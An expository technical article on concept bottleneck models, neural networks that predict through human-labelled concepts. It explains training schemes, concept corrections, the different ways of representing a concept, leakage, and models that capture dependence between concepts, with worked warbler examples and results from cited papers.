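# Neural networks that predict through human-defined concepts and the relations between them

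## How a concept bottleneck model works and which relations it leaves out

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first estimates a set of concepts and then computes its final prediction from those estimates alone. The concepts are properties or relations that people can name, such as "red wing" or "smoker". CBMs are a form of interpretable machine learning, which aims to build models whose outputs people can trace and check. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) class concept-based networks as self-interpretable, meaning that the network's own structure supplies the explanation, rather than a separate method applied to the finished network. The literature has grown quickly. Of the more than 100 works on CBMs that Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *What's in the Bottle?*, two are from 2020 and fifty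 are from 2025.

Most of these models treat their concepts as unrelated, although concepts in the world rarely are. Park (2026) points out in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too. A person who learns that a bird has a black crown will therefore expect a black throat, but a plain CBM cannot make that inference.

### Inserting a layer of concepts

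An ordinary image classifier passes pixels through many layers of numbers and outputs a score for each class. Training adjusts all the layers together until the scores match the labels. It doesn't tie any of the numbers in between to a meaning, so people call such a classifier a black-box network. A radiologist who disagrees with the output "severe arthritis" cannot check whether the network registered a bone spur, or correct it if the spur is actually a smudge on the film.

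Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the remedy its current form. Take a black-box network, choose one of its layers and resize it so that it has exactly $k$ neurons, one for each of $k$ concepts. Then add a penalty during training whenever a neuron's value departs from the label that a person gave for its concept. The part of the network up to this layer is the concept encoder $g$, and the part after it is the task predictor $f$. For an input $x$ the network computes

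$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x)),$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the list of $k$ concept activations and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. The input reaches the prediction only through $\hat{c}$, hence "bottleneck". People have to label the concepts in the training data, but at test time the network needs only the input.

Koh and colleagues built one such model to grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists use, such as narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and calcification. They built another to identify bird species from 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. Both models used a large image network as the encoder and a small task predictor, which had three layers for the knees and a single linear layer for the birds.

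Another option is to leave the black-box network unchanged and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the concepts from its activations. When Koh and colleagues tried this on the bird data, linear probes got about 9% of the concept values wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe doesn't show how to change one concept inside the network while leaving the others as they were.

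Researchers built systems that predict through named attributes before deep learning became dominant. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained binary classifiers for describable aspects of a face, such as age, to help decide whether two photographs show the same person. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used an attribute layer to recognise animal classes that had no training images. They relied on a table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each class. Networks trained directly from input to label soon became more accurate than these systems. Koh and colleagues later put the attribute layer inside such a network and systematically studied what happens when someone edits it.

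### Three ways of training

The encoder should get the concepts right and the task predictor should get the task right, and these aims can pull apart. Joint training handles both in one loss, summed over the training examples $i$:

$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big].$$

Here $L_Y$ measures the error on the task, $L_{C_j}$ measures the error on concept $j$, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept errors. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the concept labels lose their influence and the model becomes a black-box network. As $\lambda$ grows very large, training approaches sequential training, in which the encoder learns the concepts first and the task predictor then learns from the trained encoder's output. In independent training, the task predictor learns from the true concept labels and receives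 the encoder's estimates only at test time.

Koh and colleagues compared the schemes on both tasks. The X-ray error is a root mean square error on a grade from 0 to 3.

| Training | What the task predictor learns from | X-ray error | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Output of a finished encoder | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Output of an encoder still in training | 0.418 | 19.9% |

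Joint training does best on the birds because it may shift the concepts slightly towards whatever helps the task, but this makes correcting the concepts by hand less effective. On the X-rays, independent training gave the lowest error once all ten concepts were set to their true values, because its task predictor had learned from true values. In a joint model with $\lambda$ set very low, putting in the true concepts made the predictions slightly worse, because the model's activations no longer quite matched the concepts they were named after.

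### One prediction, and one correction

Take a photograph of a yellow warbler and a small CBM that has to decide whether the bird belongs to that species. The case follows one in Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*; the numbers are invented. The encoder puts out three soft concepts, meaning that each activation is a probability passed on as it stands: 0.2 for "yellow primary colour", 0.3 for "yellow crown" and 0.1 for "black throat". The task predictor is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squashes the sum $s$ into a probability:

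$$s = 3\hat{c}_1 + 2\hat{c}_2 - 4\hat{c}_3 - 2, \qquad P(\text{yellow warbler}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The score is $0.6 + 0.6 - 0.4 - 2 = -1.2$, which gives a probability of 0.23, so the model rejects the right answer. The error comes from the primary colour term, which contributes 0.6 but should contribute close to 3 for a plainly yellow bird.

Someone looking at the photograph can now intervene by replacing the wrong activation with the correct value and rerunning the task predictor. The encoder does not run again.

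| | Yellow primary colour | Yellow crown | Black throat | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| Primary colour corrected | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Crown corrected as well | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.93 |

In the X-ray experiment of Koh and colleagues, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A program, rather than a radiologist, made the corrections by looking up the true values in the dataset, so the result assumes a person who never errs about a concept. Corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer task predictor with a linear one, although the models had been about equally accurate beforehand. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict how well corrections will work. Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference.

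Some CBMs pass on raw scores, called logits, that have no natural value for "true". In these models, Koh and colleagues set a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its values in training if the concept is true and to the 5th if it is false.

An intervention of this sort changes a number in the model, and its effect on the prediction doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the thing that number represents. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee, where swelling may be an excellent sign of arthritis without causing it. In that case, correcting the model's estimate of swelling improves the prediction, but inducing swelling in the patient would not affect the disease.

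### What the plain model assumes

In the middle row of the table, the estimate for a yellow crown is still 0.3 even though a person has just established that the bird is mainly yellow. Vandenhirtz and colleagues use the warbler to make this criticism.

The cause is an assumption about probabilities. A plain CBM treats the concepts as conditionally independent given the input:

$$p(c_1, \dots, c_k \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(c_j \mid x).$$

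*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of synthetic benchmarks for CBMs, describes the encoder as a set of separate functions, one per concept, each returning the probability that its concept is present. Therefore $p(c_2 \mid x, c_1) = p(c_2 \mid x)$, which means that for a given photograph, learning the primary colour doesn't change the prediction about the crown. In Park's words, a correction "never propagates to other concepts".

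The concepts are assumed to be independent only given the input. Across a whole collection of photographs, a plain encoder's estimates for yellow bodies and yellow crowns will still rise and fall together, because the same pixels drive both. But the model doesn't link the remaining uncertainties about a single photograph. If poor light made the warbler look grey, it probably distorted both estimates, so learning that one was too low is a reason to raise the other. The assumption does no harm when the image settles every concept beyond doubt.

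In the warbler example, correcting the primary colour raises the score by only $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$, because the model leaves the crown at 0.3. If the model had also raised the crown to, say, 0.9, the score would have reached 2.4 and the probability 0.92, nearly what the person obtained in the last row by making a second correction. With 112 concepts, a person may have to make many such extra corrections.

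The loss also doesn't penalise impossible combinations, since each concept has its own separate term. A plain model may predict 0.7 for a red wing and 0.6 for a black wing on the same bird. In their bird experiments, Koh and colleagues worked around this by correcting concepts in groups, so that one answer about the wing fixed every wing-colour concept together. The relation between those concepts was therefore in the correction procedure, outside the network.

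The other assumption is that every concept feeds the task directly, so each class can draw on all of them. For the linear bird classifier, this means 112 weights for each of 200 species, or 22,400 weights. "Yellow primary colour" can affect the warbler score only through its own weight of 3, not through the crown concept. To understand why the model chose a species, a reader has to go through all 112 concepts, including ones that no birder would consult. Training may also give weight to a concept that has no bearing on the class. This is one way leakage can occur, where the prediction picks up information that the concepts' meanings do not contain.

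Knab and colleagues state that a CBM's concepts must also capture all the information the input holds about the label. No relation among the existing concepts can supply information they leave out. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give an example of such a gap in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. They described garments by eight broad categories such as "Tops", and a linear classifier given the true categories named only 60% of the garments correctly, because a T-shirt, a pullover and a shirt are all tops. Adding three concepts for the season raised its accuracy to 100%.

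### Relations to add

Kalampalikis and colleagues distinguish relations between concepts from relations between concepts and tasks. A relation between concepts can be a correlation (yellow body, yellow crown), an exclusion (an entirely red wing is not entirely black) or a hierarchy (all tops are clothes). A relation between concepts and tasks determines which concepts a class can depend on. In their garment model, the class "T-shirt" depends directly only on "Tops", and "Clothes" influences it through "Tops".

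Researchers usually represent such relations as a graph. Each node is a variable, here a concept or a task. An edge joins two nodes, and a directed edge, drawn as an arrow, shows which of the two may influence the other. In a directed acyclic graph, every edge is directed and no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. An adjacency matrix encodes the same graph, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge runs from node $i$ to node $j$, and a 0 otherwise.

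Kalampalikis and colleagues also put a 1 on the diagonal, so that each concept may depend on its own evidence. The plain CBM then has the identity matrix. For the three warbler concepts, in the order of the table, an arrow from primary colour to crown changes one entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A correlation has no direction, so it would also put a 1 in the mirror position. The plain model has an edge from every concept to every class. It has no edges among the concepts or among the classes, so its graph is bipartite. An edge in these matrices means that one concept is allowed to act on another, and training determines how strongly it does, if at all.

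Adding edges between concepts is not enough to represent relations between objects. "Smoker" may be true of Anna but not Ben, while "friends" is true of the pair. A plain CBM produces one list of $k$ activations per input and cannot record which person or pair an activation describes. If Anna's smoking is evidence about Ben because they are friends, the model needs activations for each person and each pair, and a rule for passing evidence between them.

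### The datasets

Which relations an experiment can test depends on the labels that come with its data, and three image collections recur throughout this literature.

- **CUB** (Caltech-UCSD Birds) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes per image according to Caltech (2011). The dataset's technical report, *CUB 200 2011* (2011), sorts the attributes into 28 groups such as belly colour.
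- **CelebA** holds 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, each with 40 attribute labels, as listed on MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* page. Kalampalikis and colleagues use seven facial attributes to predict whether the person is smiling.
- **Fashion-MNIST**, which Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, built from an online shop's catalogue, holds 70,000 small greyscale pictures of garments, shoes and bags in ten classes. Its only labels are the classes, so researchers derive the concepts from them.

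Most CBM papers use a version of CUB that Koh and colleagues modified. They found the attribute labels noisy and replaced them by a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labeled as having black wings. Every bird of a species therefore has the same 112 concept labels, and the whole dataset contains at most 200 different combinations. The concepts depend on one another far more rigidly than they do in living birds, which makes this version an easier test for any model that tries to learn their relations.

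## How a concept's activation is represented

In the warbler example, the network passed each concept to the task predictor as a probability. A network can instead pass a 0 or 1, an unbounded score, a vector, or a vector drawn from a probability distribution. The choice determines how much information an activation can carry and what a person has to replace to correct it.

| Form | What the encoder computes | What the task predictor receives | How a person sets the concept to "true" |
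|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | A probability | 1 if it is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | Put in 1 |
| Soft | A probability | The probability | Put in 1 |
| Logit | An unbounded score | The score | Put in a high score, commonly the 95th percentile in training |
| Embedding | Two vectors and a probability | A mixture of the two vectors | Set the probability to 1 |
| Probabilistic embedding | The mean and spread of a distribution over vectors | Vectors drawn from it, or the mean | Put in a fixed vector that stands for "present" |

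Most published models use continuous activations, according to Knab and colleagues, who conclude that no single form suits every task.

### One number per concept

For each concept, the encoder usually ends with a logit $\ell$, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability. The warbler's yellow crown had a probability of 0.3, which corresponds to a logit of about −0.85. A logit model passes on −0.85, a soft model 0.3, and a hard model 0.

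With hard concepts, the prediction can depend only on which concepts the model counts as present. This limits leakage, and Knab and colleagues report that continuous activations are more prone to it. But rounding discards the encoder's uncertainty. All three of the warbler's activations were below 0.5, so the same task predictor would receive three zeros, and the probability of "yellow warbler" would fall from 0.23 to 0.12. Rounding also makes joint training harder. A step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so small changes to the encoder don't change the task loss, and gradient descent can't use that loss to improve the encoder.

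A soft activation can carry information beyond its concept's truth value. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) built a synthetic task in which each input was generated from three hidden random numbers. The concepts were whether each number was positive, and the task was to decide whether the first two added up to more than zero. The concepts don't settle the answer when one of these two is positive and the other negative, so predicting from the signs alone would be right about 75% of the time. The hard model reached 77.8% and the soft model 98.4%, so the soft activations must have carried information about the sizes of the numbers as well as their signs.

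Low activations are ambiguous too. Knab and colleagues point out that a zero for "outdoors" can mean that the evidence for an outdoor scene is weak, that the scene is definitely indoors, or that the model is uncertain. A person who sets the concept to zero cannot specify which they mean.

Logits are harder to correct, because the sigmoid gives exactly 1 only for an infinite logit. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training logits, which Koh and colleagues used, as the usual settings for "false" and "true". This convention can fail for rare concepts. If fewer than one training image in twenty has the concept, the 95th percentile may be the logit of an image that lacks it, and the "true" setting will then be a score that means "false".

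Koh and colleagues also tried passing probabilities instead of logits in their joint bird model. The error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, perhaps because the sigmoid makes training harder, but corrections worked better.

### Two vectors per concept

The concept embedding model (CEM) of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gives each concept one vector for "present" and another for "absent". An image network first turns the input $x$ into a list of hidden numbers $h$. For each concept $i$, two small layers then compute the vectors, each with $m$ entries:

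$$c_i^+ = a(W_i^+ h + b_i^+), \qquad c_i^- = a(W_i^- h + b_i^-).$$

The $W$s and $b$s are learned weights and $a$ is a simple nonlinear function. A scoring function, which all concepts share, reads both vectors and returns the probability $p_i$ that the concept is present. The concept's activation is the mixture

$$\hat{c}_i = p_i\, c_i^+ + (1-p_i)\, c_i^-.$$

The model joins the $k$ mixtures end to end and passes them to a linear task predictor. With 112 bird concepts and 16 entries per vector, the task predictor receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112. A person who inspects the model sees only the 112 probabilities.

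Suppose that $p = 0.7$, $c^+ = (1, 0)$ and $c^- = (0, 1)$. The activation is

$$0.7\,(1, 0) + 0.3\,(0, 1) = (0.7,\ 0.3).$$

If someone confirms that the concept is present, they set $p$ to 1 and the activation becomes $(1, 0)$. Setting $p$ to 0 gives $(0, 1)$.

The network computes both vectors from the input, so they differ from one image to the next. For a second photograph, it might produce $c^+ = (0.8, 0.5)$, and the same correction would then insert that vector, whereas a soft CBM represents "true" as the number 1 for every image. A person correcting a CEM chooses which of the two vectors to use, but the network determines their values. Training compares only $p$ with the concept label, so no label restricts what else the vectors contain.

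This dependence on the image is essential to the design. If $c_i^+$ and $c_i^-$ were the same for every image, a linear task predictor with weights $w_i$ would compute

$$\sum_i w_i \cdot \hat{c}_i = \sum_i p_i\, w_i \cdot (c_i^+ - c_i^-) + \text{constant},$$

which is a weighted sum of the probabilities, exactly as in a soft CBM with a linear task predictor. Any relation that a CEM can represent and this soft CBM cannot must therefore come from what the vectors pick up from the image.

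CEM training also includes RandInt, a procedure that randomly replaces each $p_i$ with the true label, with a probability of 0.25 in the main experiments. The task predictor learns to work with the unmixed vectors it will receive whenever a person intervenes to correct a concept.

### What the embeddings gained

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared CEMs with hard and soft CBMs of similar capacity. All the models were jointly trained and used a linear task predictor. The table gives task accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

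| Task | Black-box | Hard | Soft | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 97.1 |
| CUB, 112 concepts | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| CelebA, 6 concepts | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.6 |

In the XOR task, the label is true when exactly one of two concepts is true. The hard and soft models were limited by their linear task predictors, because no weighted sum of the two concepts determines the label. A nonlinear task predictor could have solved the task from the two truth values, so the CEM's success here is not evidence that the concepts needed richer representations.

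The Dot task is a better test of an incomplete concept set. Its label indicates whether two hidden arrows point in broadly the same direction, but its two concepts only indicate how each arrow compares with a fixed reference, so even perfect concept values don't determine the label. The CelebA concept set is also incomplete. The 256 classes encode eight facial attributes, only six of which are concepts, so the true concept values still leave four possible classes.

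The CEM's lead over the soft model was less certain on the bird data, where their 95% confidence intervals overlapped (75.9 to 78.1 for the CEM, 70.4 to 76.3 for the soft model). Later comparisons gave mixed results. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured 75.9% for a CEM and 70.8% for a plain CBM. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports no gain on its version of the bird data, with 56.2 for the CEM and 56.8 for a plain CBM with a linear task predictor. The CEM was clearly ahead on four of that paper's eleven datasets, and on all four the plain model had fallen well behind a black-box network. On CelebA, for example, the black-box network scored 75.0, the plain model 71.1 and the CEM 74.7. Embeddings added little on datasets where the plain model already matched the black-box network.

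In the 2022 experiments, correcting concepts on CelebA helped the CEM far more than it helped the scalar models. On CUB, where the concepts are complete, most soft CBMs responded better than the CEM to correct interventions, but they lost accuracy quickly when given wrong values, while the CEM tolerated a few. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the wrong vector carries useful information about the task. This tolerance protects users from their own mistakes, but it also means that the prediction depends less on what the user has said about the concept.

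Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested whether the vectors still represented their concepts. They grouped test images by their vectors for a single concept and measured how consistently the images in each group had the same label for that concept. On CUB, the CEM scored 86.1 out of 100, the soft CBM 80.8, and a black-box network trained without concepts 82.1. CUB's concept labels are set by species, so a representation that sorts images by species will score well whether or not it represents the concept. The CEM's vectors did sort images by species, since an image's nearest neighbours in the space for "has white wings" tended to be birds of the same species. The CEM also scored highest on CelebA, where the labels vary more freely, with 79.5 against 75.6 for the soft CBM and 71.7 for the black-box network.

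### Distributions over vectors

When a photograph hides a bird's legs, a soft CBM still has to give one probability for "buff legs". A value of 0.5 could mean either that the legs are hidden or that their colour is borderline. Kim and colleagues designed the probabilistic concept bottleneck model (ProbCBM) to measure this kind of ambiguity separately from the probability.

For each concept, the encoder computes the mean and the variances of a normal distribution over vectors. The model also learns two fixed points, called anchors: $z^+$ for "present" and $z^-$ for "absent". It draws vectors $z$ from the distribution and converts their distances from the anchors into a probability:

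$$p(\text{present} \mid z) = \sigma\big(a\,(\lVert z - z^- \rVert - \lVert z - z^+ \rVert)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $a$ a positive learned number. A vector closer to $z^+$ gives a probability above one half. The average over the draws is the concept's probability, and the spread of the distribution is its uncertainty. The task predictor receives the drawn vectors, or simply the mean, which gives almost the same accuracy. Each concept has its own distribution, so the model does not represent covariance between concepts.

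To correct a concept, a person replaces the drawn vector with the appropriate anchor, which reduces the concept's uncertainty to zero. Unlike the vectors of a CEM, the anchors are the same for every image. When Kim and colleagues corrected every concept this way on CUB, accuracy rose to 100%, and it rose faster when they corrected the most uncertain concepts first. Without corrections, the ProbCBM was 71.8% accurate, about one percentage point above the plain CBM and four below the CEM.

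The uncertainty estimates are not always reliable. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) shows randomly chosen images for which a ProbCBM often reported low uncertainty about concepts that were hard to see. The paper gives only a few examples and proposes a competing method.

### More information, less certain meaning

The case for richer representations is strongest when the concept set is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compares two models trained on birds with only 22 concepts. An independently trained soft CBM reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid CBM, which adds a side-channel of 500 unnamed activations, reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well. The hybrid also responded well to corrections, because its training penalized task errors made after all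 the concepts had been set to their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when concepts are incomplete, any CBM explains its predictions only partially, so people may as well use the more accurate one.

The models differ in whether the listed concepts fully determine the prediction, which that argument leaves out. In a hard CBM they do, even when it predicts the wrong species. In a model with a side-channel or an embedding, two birds can have identical concept probabilities and still receive different predictions, and the listed concepts don't show why.

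The extra information can also undermine corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, added noise to bird photographs and then corrected every concept. The plain CBM ended up as accurate as on clean photographs, since each correction had replaced an activation with a constant. The CEM remained significantly less accurate, because its vectors still carried information from the noisy image. Their remedy, MixCEM, builds each vector from a fixed part $\bar{c}_i$ and an image-dependent part $r_i(x)$:

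$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar{c}_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

$H(p_i)$ is the entropy of the concept prediction, which is 1 when $p_i$ is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the prediction becomes certain. The model keeps about 92% of the image-dependent part at $p_i = 0.99$, but only about 12% at $p_i = 0.7$. Noisy images tend to make the concept predictions less certain, which moves the vectors towards their fixed values, though this safeguard is less effective when the network is overconfident.

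Even on ordinary images, correcting only some of the concepts can make a prediction worse. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) found that these corrections did more harm in hybrid CBMs when the concept set was less complete. A correction changes the concept's activation but not the side-channel, and the task predictor may have learned to use the two together. Training for the case where every concept is correct did not reliably prevent this, and people will usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues reduced the harm substantially by also penalising the model whenever one more correction increased the task loss.

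## Statistical dependence between concepts

Richer activations do not link one concept to another. A CEM still computes each concept's probability separately, so correcting the warbler's primary colour leaves the crown at 0.3. To update the crown, the model needs a joint distribution over the concepts, $p(c_1, \dots, c_k \mid x)$, that does not split into one factor per concept. When a person supplies the values $c_S$ of some concepts, the rules of probability then give the rest:

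$$p(c_{\text{rest}} \mid x, c_S) = \frac{p(c_S, c_{\text{rest}} \mid x)}{p(c_S \mid x)}.$$

The 112 bird concepts allow $2^{112}$ combinations, too many to list, so the distribution needs a compact formula. Researchers have tried a chain of predictions, a Gaussian, an energy function and a mixture of hidden classes. The choice affects which relations the model can represent and how hard it is to compute the fraction above.

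Concept errors come in clusters. In *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a plain CBM trained on CUB got 96.4% of individual concept values right. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have got all 112 concepts right on fewer than 2% of the photographs, but it did so on 36.4%. Part of the clustering occurs because some photographs are harder than others. Because errors cluster, one wrong concept is a sign of further errors in the same photograph.

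### Predicting the concepts in order

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the concepts in a fixed order and let each prediction depend on the ones before it:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(c_i \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

In this autoregressive model, each concept has its own small two-layer network, which receives the image features and the values of all earlier concepts. If "fur" comes before "scales", the network for "scales" can learn to return almost zero whenever fur is present.

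To make a prediction, the model draws a hard value (not a probability) for the first concept, feeds it into the network for the second, and continues to the end of the list. It repeats this 200 times and averages the task predictor's outputs.

Correcting one concept affects the predictions for later concepts, because their networks take the corrected value as an input, but it does not affect earlier ones. Suppose a bird's crown and primary colour are both yellow, and the model predicts the crown first. It gives the crown a probability of 0.3 of being yellow, and it gives a yellow primary colour a probability of 0.9 if the crown is yellow and 0.1 if it is not. When a person confirms that the primary colour is yellow, the model has already sampled the crown colour, and 70% of the samples are wrong.

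Havasi and colleagues handle this by weighting the draws. The model fixes the corrected concepts, draws the others in order as before, and gives each complete draw $c$ the weight

$$w = \prod_{i \in S} p(c_i \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}),$$

which is the probability that the corrected values would have had in that draw. Draws with a yellow crown get a weight of 0.9 and the rest get 0.1. The crown's probability becomes

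$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = 0.79.$$

With enough draws, this method gives the exact answer. It becomes unreliable when the model had assigned the corrected values very low probability, because a few draws then receive most of the total weight.

The first test used hospital records from 17,289 patients to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15 through 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Compared with a hard CBM that predicted its concepts independently, the autoregressive model raised task accuracy from 46.6% to 48.5% and the share of cases with every concept right from 38.7% to 41.0%. On CUB, task accuracy rose from 79.5% to 81.7%, and the share of photographs with every concept right rose from 68.0% to 81.4%. The gain was probably larger on CUB because the chain can learn to produce only the few combinations of concepts that the species-level labels allow.

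Havasi and colleagues then corrected the concepts one group at a time, through all five groups of vital signs in the hospital data and every attribute group in CUB. The corrections helped the autoregressive model most on both datasets. Soft models with sequential or joint training still made mistakes after every concept had its true value.

### A Gaussian over the logits

The stochastic concept bottleneck model (SCBM) of Vandenhirtz and colleagues has no order. Its encoder outputs a mean for each concept's logit and a covariance matrix for all of them, which together define a multivariate normal distribution:

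$$\eta \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x), \Sigma(x)\big), \qquad p(c_i = 1 \mid \eta_i) = \sigma(\eta_i).$$

An entry of $\Sigma$ away from the diagonal states how strongly two logits vary together. The model draws 100 sets of logits, turns each into zeros and ones, and averages the resulting task predictions. With $M$ draws, the training loss is

$$-\log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \prod_{i=1}^{k} p\big(c_i \mid \eta_i^{(m)}\big) \;+\; \lambda_1 L_Y \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_{i \neq j} \big|(\Sigma^{-1})_{ij}\big|.$$

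The first term rewards draws in which all the concepts are correct, and $L_Y$ is the task loss. The last term penalises entries of the inverse covariance matrix. A zero entry means that two concepts have no direct link once the others are fixed, so the penalty favours few direct links.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues built a global version and an image-dependent version. The global version learns one covariance matrix for the whole dataset, which a person can display as a single chart of related concepts. The image-dependent version predicts a new matrix for each image, so yellow bodies and yellow crowns can be strongly correlated in one photograph and weakly in another. The image-dependent version did better on both photographic datasets, but the global version responded slightly better to corrections on synthetic data that had one fixed covariance.

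A correction uses a standard property of the normal distribution. Fixing the logits in $S$ at new values $\eta'_S$ changes the mean and covariance of the remaining logits $R$ to

$$\bar\mu_R = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(\eta'_S - \mu_S), \qquad \bar\Sigma_R = \Sigma_{RR} - \Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SR}.$$

Take two concepts, yellow primary colour and yellow crown, with mean logits of 0.5 and −0.4, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. At these means, their probabilities are about 0.62 and 0.40. A person confirms the primary colour, and the model fixes the first logit at 2.5. For the crown,

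$$\bar\mu = -0.4 + 0.8\,(2.5 - 0.5) = 1.2, \qquad \bar\Sigma = 1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36.$$

At the new mean, the probability of a yellow crown is about 0.77. The crown's logit is also less uncertain, because its variance is smaller. A covariance of −0.8, which might represent two colours that rarely occur together, would have lowered the mean to −2.0 and the probability to 0.12. With a covariance of zero, the probability would have stayed at 0.40, as in a plain CBM.

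A person supplies only "true" or "false", so the result depends on the value chosen for the first logit. The 95th-percentile rule of Koh and colleagues can move that logit the wrong way. If the model had already predicted a logit of 3.0 and the percentile was 2.5, confirming the primary colour would lower its logit and make a yellow crown less likely. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore require the logit to move in the direction of the correction. Their rule searches a 99% confidence region around the predicted means for the logits that make the person's answers most probable. For a single concept with a variance of 1, the logit always moves by 2.58. In the example, the first logit becomes 3.08 and the probability of a yellow crown, computed at its mean logit, rises to 0.84.

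Park objects that this treats the correction as more informative than it is. The person has said that the primary colour is yellow, not that its logit is 3.08. Exact conditioning would average over every logit compatible with the answer. This integral has no closed form, but it is easy to compute numerically for two concepts. Exact conditioning would raise the crown's probability only from 0.42 to 0.47, whereas the confidence-region rule raises it to about 0.83. The rule can therefore change the probabilities of related concepts much more than the model's own distribution warrants.

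Even so, it worked well in the experiments of Vandenhirtz and colleagues. They used synthetic data with 100 concepts, CUB, and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. For CIFAR-10, a language model proposed 143 concepts, and CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image, supplied the labels. Before any corrections, the image-dependent SCBM reached 69.9% on CUB and 71.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.7% and 69.7% for a hard CBM. As concepts were corrected, its accuracy rose faster than that of the hard CBM, a CEM or the autoregressive model, especially over the first few corrections. The autoregressive model caught up only when nearly all the concepts had been corrected. Vandenhirtz and colleagues trained the CEM without RandInt so that no model was trained with corrections, which put the CEM at a disadvantage compared with its usual form.

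### An energy for every combination

Xu and colleagues model the input, the concepts and the class label $y$ together. Their energy-based model (ECBM) assigns each combination a number, called its energy, which is low when the parts fit together:

$$E(x, c, y) = E_{\text{class}}(x, y) + \lambda_c \sum_{i=1}^{k} E_{\text{concept}}(x, c_i) + \lambda_g E_{\text{global}}(c, y).$$

The class energy compares the image with a label, and the concept energies compare it with each concept separately. The global energy represents the relations. A neural network computes it from all the concepts and the label together, so it can represent relations among three or more concepts, whereas a covariance matrix describes only pairwise relations. During training, the model learns to give true combinations a lower energy than a sample of false ones.

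After a correction, the probability of any completion is proportional to $e^{-E}$:

$$p(c_{\text{rest}}, y \mid x, c_S) = \frac{e^{-E(x, c, y)}}{\sum_{c'_{\text{rest}},\, y'} e^{-E(x, c', y')}}.$$

If only the crown were unknown, and a yellow crown had an energy 1.5 lower than any other, its probability would be $1/(1 + e^{-1.5}) = 0.82$. With many unknown concepts, the sum in the denominator has too many terms to compute, so Xu and colleagues search for a low-energy combination instead. Even for an ordinary prediction, they let each unknown concept take any value between 0 and 1, adjust the concepts and the label by gradient descent, and round the result.

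The ECBM got all 112 concepts right on 71.3% of CUB photographs, against 36.4% for the plain CBM and 39.6% for a CEM. On CelebA, it got all eight concepts right on 47.8% of images, against 38.1% for the CBM and 45.7% for the CEM. Its class accuracy before corrections was also the highest of the concept-based models, at 81.2% on CUB and 34.3% on CelebA.

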